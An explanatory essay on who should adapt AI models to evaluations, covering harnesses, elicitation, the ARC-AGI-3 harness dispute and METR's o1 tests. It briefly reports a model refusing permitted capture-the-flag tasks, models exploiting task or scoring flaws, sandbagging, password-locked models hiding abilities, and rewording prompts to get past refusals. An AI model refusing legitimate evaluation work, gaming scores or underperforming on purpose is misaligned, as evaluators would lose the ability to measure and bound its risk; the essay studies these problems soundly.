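# Who should adapt an AI model to an unfamiliar evaluation

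## What adapting a model to a test involves

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or of how it tends to behave. Early evaluations mostly asked a model questions and marked its answers. In many evaluations now, the model acts as an agent, working through a task over many steps by running commands on a computer, reading the results and choosing what to do next. A language model only takes in and produces text, so other software has to pass its commands to the computer, return the results and end the attempt at some point. That software is called the harness (many engineers say "scaffold"), and it consists of the prompts, tools, memory and loop around the model. Someone has to fit the harness to the model and the test before the model can be scored, and the score depends in part on how well they do it.

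### One task and what it needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a private collection of capture-the-flag challenges. In these, the agent must find a weakness in a program or a remote machine and use it to get a hidden string of text, the "flag". AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the institute ran nine models on 71 such challenges, ten attempts each. In one sample task, which AISI made up to resemble the real ones, the agent cannot log in to a remote machine but can read the source code of a service that accepts connections on that machine's port 8421. The flag has the form flag{...}.

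A model needs tools before it can start the task. AISI supplied five: a Python interpreter, a Linux command line, two programs that turn compiled software back into a readable form, and a "submit" tool for handing in the flag. The harness has to describe each tool in a form the model can use and recognize when the model's reply is a tool call. The model also needs instructions. A 144-word system prompt told the agent to work without user input and explained the tools. The task prompt gave the answer format, without which the agent might submit a correct solution in a form that would be marked wrong.

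Memory needs careful thought because a model can read only so much text at once (its context window), and most of these attempts ran to between 100 and 800 messages. At every step, AISI's harness sent the model all the earlier messages, without its private reasoning, and the attempt ended if the window overflowed. Other harnesses summarize older messages and continue. AISI also set a token budget of 2.5 million per attempt, which capped the text the model could read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). Within that budget, the agent could submit any number of flags, and if it produced a message with no tool call, the harness sent a line urging it to continue.

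Refusals spoiled the results of the model that AISI labels B4. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to break into a machine looks like one. B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typically entered an apology through the submit tool, which it called 60,000 times over 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve challenges it had never tried. Rewording the prompt sometimes gets past refusals. A cleaner remedy is to use a version of the model without the training that causes them, but only the developer can supply one if the model's weights are private.

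Adaptation includes all the work needed to run a particular model on a particular test, including fixing bugs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports that a normal round of this work takes at least one to two weeks. METR's staff get access to the new model, debug its interface, choose a harness using a small set of development tasks, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run every task in a larger set six times and check whether the model cheated and whether its token budget was big enough.

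Elicitation overlaps with adaptation but goes further by deliberately trying to draw out the best performance a model can give on a task. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a problem up, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticize one another. AISI estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term slightly more loosely, to mean drawing out whatever level of ability the evaluation is about. It also warns that an evaluator who tunes the setup on the same questions that produce the final score risks a score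 that is too high.

### Who can do the work

The developer's engineers know what kinds of tool call the model saw in training, which settings suit it and which interface loses information. Small choices about these things can change a model's score a lot. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from using its own newer interface. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on another benchmark through its own interface than through the generic one that most services accept. An outsider who picked the generic interface for convenience would have greatly underestimated the model and might never have found out.

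The evaluator knows which ability each task is meant to measure, which failures come from a broken task, and what would count as cheating. Some of this knowledge can't be shared. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, written before AISI changed its name, argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

The model can use only what the other two give it. It can write a helper script or keep notes in a file, if the harness has a place to save them, but it cannot raise its token budget or recover a message that the harness has deleted. Models can do a fair amount of the adapting if they are given more freedom. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes harnesses that improve themselves, and reports that GLM-5, a Chinese model, went from 42.9% to 57.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Both scores are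 for held-out tasks, which were not used in the revisions. The benchmark's checker, which people had written, still decided what counted as a pass.

### The score and the ceiling

It helps to write a score as S(m, h, b), the result of model m in harness h with budget b. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) writes an agent's score as a function of expenditure alone, and adds in a note that performance can vary a good deal with how people elicit the agent. Including h makes that dependence explicit.

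The token budget, b, also affects the result. Ability is often reported as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled human needs, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of known length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses an 80% success rate and shows how much the horizon changes with the budget. On AISI's cyber tasks, the estimated horizon at the current frontier is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, the cap in the capture-the-flag runs above, and about 14 hours with 50 million tokens.

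The ceiling is the best score over all the harnesses that a capable user could build within the budget:

C(m, b) = the maximum of S(m, h, b) over every harness h that a capable user could build within b

Under-elicitation is the gap between the ceiling and the measured score, C(m, b) − S(m, h, b). Its size depends heavily on who counts as a "capable user". A lone amateur and a state intelligence service would build different harnesses, so AISI relates elicitation to the attacker's skills, knowledge and computing resources. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024) aimed at what "moderate" effort could reach, including some retraining, since someone who steals a model can retrain it. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses, and nobody has found a clear cutoff for how much effort should count.

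A harness cannot raise a score above what the model is able to do, so a score is a lower bound on ability. An agent that captures 30% of the flags can capture at least 30%. The rest may be beyond the model, or it might capture more of them with a working decompiler. This assumes that the successes were real and that luck did not inflate the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a METR test of the model GPT-5.4 in which the first-pass results implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them.

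A claim that a model is safe needs an upper bound on the risk it poses. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, or seriously help someone who wants to, for instance in attacking well-defended computer systems. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a way to produce a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in use. Testers choose the measure of risk, build a stand-in task, get the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate. If they do a poor job of getting the model's best performance, the number will be too low and the model will look safer than it is.

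Companies have tied decisions about deployment and safeguards to such results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had become the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also names capability thresholds that would call for stronger mitigations. An under-elicited score can put a model below a threshold that it actually meets. This can happen by accident, unlike sandbagging, in which a model or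 its developer underperforms on purpose.

### Two invented examples

Small faults add up over a long task. Suppose a model has the skill to complete a 20-step task 90% of the time, but the harness expects tool calls in a slightly different format from the one the model usually writes, and each step has a 2% chance of a malformed call that ends the attempt. The chance of completing all 20 steps without such an error is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the measured success rate is about 60% (0.9 × 0.67). The formatting errors eliminate a third of the model's successes, though someone skimming the transcripts might dismiss them as rare. On a 100-step task with the same underlying skill, the score would be about 12%.

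This fault is easy to repair by having the harness let the model retry once after a malformed call. Malformed calls then end an attempt only when two occur in a row, which has a 0.04% chance of happening at each step, and the success rate on the 20-step task returns to about 89%. Real connection faults can lower scores more than the one in this invented example. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment on coding tasks in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with the full adapter.

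In the second invented example, two models are each tested in two harnesses. Harness X offers only a command line. Harness Y also summarizes older messages when the context window fills. Model A scores 50% in X and 55% in Y. Model B writes at great length, fills its window early, and scores 40% in X and 70% in Y. A leads by 10 points in X and B leads by 15 in Y, though neither model has changed. If a company set its danger threshold at 60%, testing only in X would clear both models, even though B, the lower scorer in X, crosses the threshold in Y.

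Rankings of real models shift in this way on some benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across harnesses. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, and only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, though the uncertainty around the lower figure runs from almost zero to 0.58. However, Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses and found that no harness led consistently, and that on the hardest tasks changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Model B's situation resembles the exceptions they found, which were particular pairings of model and harness.

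### A ceiling or a comparison

Measuring what a model can do and comparing models under equal conditions require different experiments. To measure what a model can do, a tester looks for the harness that suits it best and tries to get close to C(m, b). To compare models, the tester holds h and b fixed and changes only m, which usually means using the same standardized harness for every model. Epoch AI advises using a standardized harness to compare models and using leading commercial products such as Claude Code to assess frontier capability. OpenAI separates the two kinds of claim in much the same way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants the scoring to be identical in either case, but would let prompts and settings vary when the aim is a model's best performance.

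Who should adapt the model may also depend on whether the test is meant to find a model's ceiling or to compare models. A developer that spends a month tuning a harness for its own model is doing roughly what a determined user would do, which helps in finding the ceiling. But if a rival's score comes from a harness that somebody set up in an afternoon, the gap between the two scores reflects the difference in effort as well as the difference between the models. For a comparison, it matters more that one party treats every model alike, and an outside evaluator is better placed to do that.

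Even then, two models treated equally may not lose the same number of points. The measured difference between them in one harness is the difference between their ceilings minus the difference in their under-elicitation. If Y is the best harness anyone could build for the invented models, A's ceiling is 15 points below B's. Harness X leaves A 5 points below its ceiling and B 30 points below its own, so A scores 10 points higher than B in X.

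## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games for testing AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026 and tested models on it using its own deliberately plain harness. In July, OpenAI argued that scores from this harness greatly understated what its model GPT-5.6 Sol could do. By September, ARC Prize was publishing two sets of scores for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, one from the plain harness and one from a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The games do not test for dangerous capabilities, but the case allows an unusually direct comparison between an evaluator's setup and a developer's.

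### The games and the scoring

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. No instructions explain the controls or the goal. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

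The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the action count of a typical person who finished it, divides that by the model's count, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. The attempt ends when the model has used five times the human count. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first. Only moves in the game count as actions, and the model has no limit on how long it can think between them.

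Suppose a model matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck. It has finished three levels out of five, but its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. The benchmark is very sensitive to memory because a model that forgets what a key does has to press it again to find out, and the extra moves sharply lower its score.

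The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition.

### Why ARC Prize wanted a minimal harness

ARC Prize wanted its official leaderboard to show how close AI models were to general intelligence, by which it means the ability to handle problems that nobody prepared the system for. Someone who knows the games can write so much of that knowledge into a harness that the model hardly matters. For example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A high score from a specially built harness might therefore measure its builders' skill.

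ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It called this testing without a harness, although some software still had to send each frame, find the chosen action in the model's reply and manage the history. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the current version of this software accepts either an action named in ordinary text or a structured reply with exactly one action, and asks again if a structured reply is invalid.

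The foundation also had some early evidence for its policy. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then ran them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that engineered harnesses do well on games their developers have seen, but that this success does not carry over to new ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also presented the two scores with the harness as a contrast between a known game and an unfamiliar one.

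The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. The foundation says the researchers worked from three games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, so TR87 may also have been new to them. If it was, their harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The same two scores can also count against a minimal harness, because Opus 4.6 could play the TR87 variant almost perfectly but the official setup would have recorded 0%.

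Later results suggest that a harness built for these games can carry over to games its developers have not seen. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The foundation reserves its fully private games for that competition. ARC Prize's broader objection still applies. A system that people designed for one kind of puzzle may be no better at anything else, and its score still reflects their work as well as the model's.

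### Notes, and a change to the prompt

Even the minimal harness gave the model some memory by carrying its visible replies forward. The original prompt ended, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model that explained its thinking in its reply could read that explanation when it chose its next move.

The old prompt only hinted that models could write down context for later, and GPT and Gemini models replied with just an action, such as "ACTION1". On June 1, 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to write down this context. ARC Prize did not rerun the six models it had already tested, because doing so would have cost about $40,000. It did not name them, but by then it had published scores for six models, four at launch and then GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43% therefore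 almost certainly comes from the old prompt, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, had the new one.

ARC Prize later named this setup the Standard harness and described it as letting a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The benchmark has always had this feature, but in June the option became clear enough for every company's models to use it.

Before the prompt changed, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used 160 replays and reasoning traces to investigate why models were doing so badly. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly noticed that objects moved as mirror images of each other, but it kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble compressing what it saw into a theory. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the normal setup, so ARC Prize based this analysis on a separate run that asked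 for fuller explanations.

A player that forgot its conclusions between moves might behave in much the same way. Transcripts show that a model keeps returning to discarded ideas, but someone has to change the harness to find out whether it would still do so with a better memory.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI made that change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company found the score puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's engineers looked through some of the attempts, as ARC Prize had done with the earlier model, and found two problems with the harness.

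The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning before each visible reply, and in its own products that reasoning stays in the conversation. Suppose the model works out that a switch on the left opens a door on the right, then replies with "ACTION3" and a short note. On the next turn, the harness would show it the move, the note and the new frame, but not the reasoning. If the note didn't mention the door, the model would have to work out the connection again. AISI's capture-the-flag harness, described earlier, also left private reasoning out of the history.

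The second problem was that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters to write out, so at most 42 frames would fit, and a hard level can take hundreds of actions. The oldest messages are also a bad choice to delete in these games, because they cover the tutorial level, where the model learned the controls.

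OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the newer of its two interfaces for developers, and used a setting for each problem. With retained reasoning, each request to the model includes an identifier for its previous response, and OpenAI's system restores the private reasoning that came with that response, which the person running the test does not see. With compaction, the system summarizes a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary, so a rule from level 1 can stay in the summary after the frames that revealed it are gone. OpenAI set the limit at 175,000 tokens. Grids in this format take about one token per character, so the model had roughly as much room as before.

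On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings on. It wrote a sixth as much text with the settings on, so the extra 25 points did not come from a larger token budget. OpenAI attributes much of the reduction to retained reasoning, because the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

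The developer tested its own model on games that anyone can study and published one score for the two settings together, so the contribution of each is unclear. Still, the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own tests of the next model later showed a larger effect.

OpenAI looked for a fault because it thought the score was too low. In a dangerous-capability test, a low score is good news for the developer, so it would have less reason to look for faults. In a cyber evaluation, the same two faults could easily be mistaken for a limit on the model's ability.

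### What 38.3% can be compared with

Five days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set an official record of 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that score with OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol. But Opus 5's score, like Sol's official 7.8%, comes from the semi-private games, while the 38.3% comes from the public ones. The only fair comparison for 38.3% is Sol's 13.3% on the same public games.

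There is also no reliable way to convert scores between the public and semi-private sets. With the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was a bit under 60% of its public one. Applying that ratio to 38.3% would give about 22%, which is below Opus 5's score, but nobody has shown that the ratio holds for a different harness. ARC Prize's technical report and June announcement said the public games were easier than the semi-private ones, but its *Official Testing Policy* now says they are harder.

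The two models had also run at different reasoning settings. Sol's official score came from its maximum setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that ARC Prize had time to run Opus 5 only at "High", one of two settings it used for the model on other tests, because the testing window was short. Opus 5 might have scored more than 30.2% with more reasoning.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Critics questioned whether the setup was neutral. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the same minimal harness would have held back OpenAI's model more than Anthropic's, much as harness X held back invented model B. The public exchange did not settle the point.

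In his reply, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. He accepted that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He also said there had been a lot of discussion with OpenAI about how best to test its models, especially with compaction.

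That discussion is in slight tension with ARC Prize's policy that providers should not expect repeated rounds of optimization based on its feedback. The policy is meant to stop companies from tuning their models to the test. But an evaluator has to talk to the people who trained a model to learn which settings it needs, and those conversations can reveal a good deal about the test.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

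For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran both arrangements itself on the semi-private games. The Standard harness was the minimal one with notes. The new Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
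|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter gave a higher score for less money at every level of reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. On games solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

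Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and hardly any in the adapter, partly because scores in the adapter were already near the maximum. A model with a poor memory may also be able to partly compensate by reasoning more at each step. In the Standard harness, "low" effort scored worse than "none", so scores did not rise steadily with effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences in the table could be chance.

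If "none" in the bottom row means that Astra wrote no private reasoning, there was no reasoning to retain, and the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. ARC Prize did not test retained reasoning and compaction separately.

ARC Prize's published policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that. A comparison between Astra and a model held to the limit would therefore reflect a difference in spending as well as a difference in models.

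With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. But the comparison that spread was 7.8% against 99.9%. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage used that pair without saying that the scores came from different harnesses. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%.

With the adapter, OpenAI and ARC Prize divided the work in a way that neither had proposed at the start. OpenAI supplied the memory features, which it had built for its customers. ARC Prize chose the games, connected the features, ran the tests and published the result. OpenAI did not need to see the semi-private games in advance to help its model do well on them. The games do pass through its servers during a test, but ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain that data.

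### Notes and tools that Astra made for itself

Even in the Standard harness, Astra adapted considerably on its own by developing a compact shorthand for its notes. One line recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, that the player was carrying nothing, and which way the player faced. Other lines mapped the controls to places on the screen or listed the moves still to make. ARC Prize had seen other models use shorthand, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The notes probably helped Astra get much further than Sol had with the same minimal memory.

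ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that gave it access to far more information. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a system that writes every observation, action and outcome to a log file, which the agent searches with ordinary text-search commands or code it writes itself. The paper reports that this still worked on logs of more than 100,000 lines. The log stays complete when the context window fills, so the agent can go back for a detail that seemed trivial 500 moves earlier. Compaction can lose such details because the choice of what to keep is made before anyone knows what will matter.

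Given a sandbox for running code, Astra wrote new tools for each game, including programs to read the board, model the rules and search for a plan. In a maze game with guards, it began with maze_solver.py, then wrote combat_solver.py to handle fighting and patrol_solver.py to predict where the guards would go. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. People had built the log and the sandbox, but Astra wrote the game-specific programs without being told that the game had guards.

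ARC Prize treats these runs as a result for the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It gives no PRO-LONG score for Astra alongside the tools, so it is hard to say how much the tools added to what the adapter could already do.

Besides memory and tools, the way a harness presents each frame might matter. ARC-AGI-3 sends frames as grids of numbers in text, which is a poor way to show a picture. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. With the raw numbers, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24. With an image, a written breakdown of the scene and the ability to run Python, it needed 6, against about 10 for a person. Each form had only one trial, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the gap is large enough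 to cast doubt on ARC Prize's early claim that perception was not holding models back. ARC Prize had inferred this from the success of the Duke harness on TR87, but that success shows only that perception is not always the obstacle.

### Which setup tests the model

ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent model should decide for itself what to remember. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, leaves note-taking to the model, and applies the same conditions to every company. Chollet had similarly argued at launch that ordinary people can play these games without instructions or special tools, so a general AI should not need handmade help either.

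OpenAI thinks testers should run a model the way its developer trained it and the way people use it. A model that learned to rely on its earlier reasoning is at a disadvantage when it can no longer see that reasoning, just as it would be with an unfamiliar tool format. OpenAI recommends its own production settings even for comparisons between models, because they best match real use.

The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position more than ARC Prize's. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment before. The Standard harness keeps only what the model wrote in its reply, so the model retains less than the testers did. The harness is a legitimate test of note-taking, which some real tasks require. But the 7.8% was a misleading estimate of how well the model can learn a new game, and any conclusion about the distance to human ability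 that rested on it was misleading too.

ARC Prize has a better case when the aim is to compare companies. Provider features differ, and some companies may have none. If an open model's creator doesn't offer access to it, ARC Prize tests it through another company's service, which may not have features designed for that model. The Standard harness also separates strong models better, because scores of 98% and 99.9% with the adapter leave little to compare. Still, the dispute over the older interface shows how hard it is for an evaluator to find a neutral setup.

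The boundary between model and harness may not last. In its technical report, ARC Prize predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own systems. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting method and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. The foundation's rules already allowed a model to use its own tools behind the interface, where testers could not see them. Once a company builds memory management into its service, an evaluator who turns it off is testing a configuration that few customers use.

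Provider features also make a test harder to inspect. ARC Prize can read the notes a model leaves in the Standard harness, but it cannot read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. This matters mainly when the company or the model might prefer a low score, because evaluators would lose one way of checking whether the model was trying. The Standard harness has a different weakness in that situation, because a company could get a low score just by not telling evaluators which settings its model needs. Nothing suggests that this happened with ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI had good reason to want the settings on.

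### Results since September

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and says it will label them clearly. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that every model result on the benchmark uses one or the other, but its *Results* table, which gives one score per entry, does not show which. By late November the table listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from a provider adapter, but the table does not show whether the Google and Anthropic scores did too.

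Banwait lists provider-adapter scores of about 99.9% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 99.99% for GPT-5.5. These scores are self-reported and come from the public games, for which anyone can tune a harness. ARC Prize lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35%.

The table still lists the older models at their original scores, with GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%. There is no adapter result from ARC Prize for GPT-5.6 to compare with Astra's. A reader of the table would see OpenAI's score rise from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, with no sign that the harness had changed as well as the model.

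## Outside evaluators and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. These models reasoned privately at length before each reply, and the harnesses that evaluators had built for earlier models suited them poorly. METR tested all three, and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested o1. Other models overtook o1 long ago, but its tests are a good record of outsiders trying to adapt an unfamiliar kind of model in a short time. The evaluators of o1 found many of the faults themselves by reading transcripts, whereas with ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI told the evaluator which settings its model needed.

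### METR's rules for sorting failures

METR had published guidelines for this kind of work in March 2024. Evaluators could improve the harness as much as they liked on a development set of tasks, but METR asked them to take the score from a separate test set so that the tuning wouldn't inflate it.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports scores on some of the same tasks its authors had used to develop their harness, so the results might have been too high. The authors thought the effect was small, because most of their changes were bug fixes or general advice to the agent, and the agents seemed to do about as well on new tasks. They still recommended using separate sets of tasks for development and scoring.

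Under METR's method, the evaluator does some basic elicitation, then considers how easily someone could fix each remaining failure. A failure is spurious if it has little to do with ability, a small change removes it, and the same change would work on almost any other task. Examples include a harness bug that cuts off part of the task instructions, a refusal, and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the token budget left.

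A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, a model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and it is unclear whether a better harness would help.

METR calls the remaining failures tradeoffs, meaning that they are easy to fix but the fix may cause problems elsewhere. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would let it finish that task but might cause careless mistakes in others.

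Evaluators should repair all spurious failures, even those that first appear on the test set. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They should try to reduce real failures on the development set but leave any that appear in the final test. They can either repair failures classed as tradeoffs at test time or work on them beforehand, as long as they address at least the five most important types of failure.

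Counting a refused run as a success could give AISI's model B4, which refused many capture-the-flag challenges, credit for challenges it never tried. That is a cautious assumption in a dangerous-capability test, but in a comparison between companies it would favor the model that refused most.

According to METR's practical tests for borderline cases, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious bad habit, and the habit should consistently cause errors in the same direction. For example, a model has a spurious problem if it always underestimates how many tokens a plan will use, but a real one if it guesses too high as often as too low.

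These tests work less well when the harness makes the cause of a failure hard to see. METR lists trouble using information from earlier in a task as a real failure. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have this trouble in ARC-AGI-3, but much of it went away when OpenAI changed two settings. An evaluator who followed the guidelines in good faith could have misclassified Sol's failures.

### How someone else can check the sorting

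A third party can check the work by reading the test transcripts. Every run that counts as a failure needs a written explanation. The failure must be real or a tradeoff, and the evaluator must have a good reason for leaving it in. For example, it may never have appeared on the development set, the evaluator may have tried to fix it and failed, or a fix may have worked on the development set but not on the test set. Failures that remain after the evaluator has dealt with the five biggest causes are also acceptable.

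METR added checks against deliberate low scoring. Evaluators may exclude or rerun broken attempts, but if the total falls significantly as a result, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the test. Failures on very easy tasks suggest that the elicitation was poor. Evaluators can also try their full procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure misses that ability, it might also miss a hidden ability in the model being evaluated.

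At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggested testing this claim later by having another team try to improve it. This is a stronger check than reading transcripts, which show only the failures that occurred with one harness.

METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall naturally into these groups. In its guide to autonomy evaluations, METR estimated that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation in about a month. It warned that the result could be too low if a fixable weakness never showed up as a particular failure, and too high if evaluators excused real failures.

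### METR's tests of o1-preview and o1

METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks in general autonomy and AI research. It had about ten days with o1-preview, roughly a third of the time it estimated it needed. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities.

This conclusion was sensible because the transcripts contained strong reasoning and planning, and a few days of METR's work on the harness had raised performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when time ran out. If METR's changes had stopped helping, it would have had some reason to think the model was near its ceiling, but they were still improving performance.

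METR later tested an early version of o1 and saw much the same thing. In the baseline harness, o1 scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a level that people reach in about one hour. In a harness tailored to it, o1 reached a level that takes people about two hours. The model was the same, so the first result seriously underestimated its ability. The higher score doesn't show that o1 was better than Claude, which might also have improved with a tailored harness.

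These hours are useful for comparing the two harnesses, but they are not comparable with the time horizons METR introduced in 2025. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than both models, at around 50 minutes on that measure.

METR judged about 70% of the observed failures to be spurious, but it used the word broadly. In its experience with earlier models, a small amount of effort fixed only about half of such problems.

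Suppose an agent fails 60 tasks out of 100 and these proportions hold. About 42 of the failures are spurious, and a little work would remove about 21 of them. If the agent completed all 21 of those tasks, its score would rise from 40% to 61%. If all 42 spurious failures were removed and it completed those tasks too, its score would be 82%. Both figures are probably too high, since an agent that gets past a formatting error may fail for another reason. Still, an evaluator who has measured 40% can't safely rule out that the agent could reach 60%.

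If a company's danger threshold falls in that range, a ten-day test may end before anyone knows whether the model exceeds it. The company could then release the model and learn what it can do with a better harness only after customers build one.

### The joint test by the US and UK institutes

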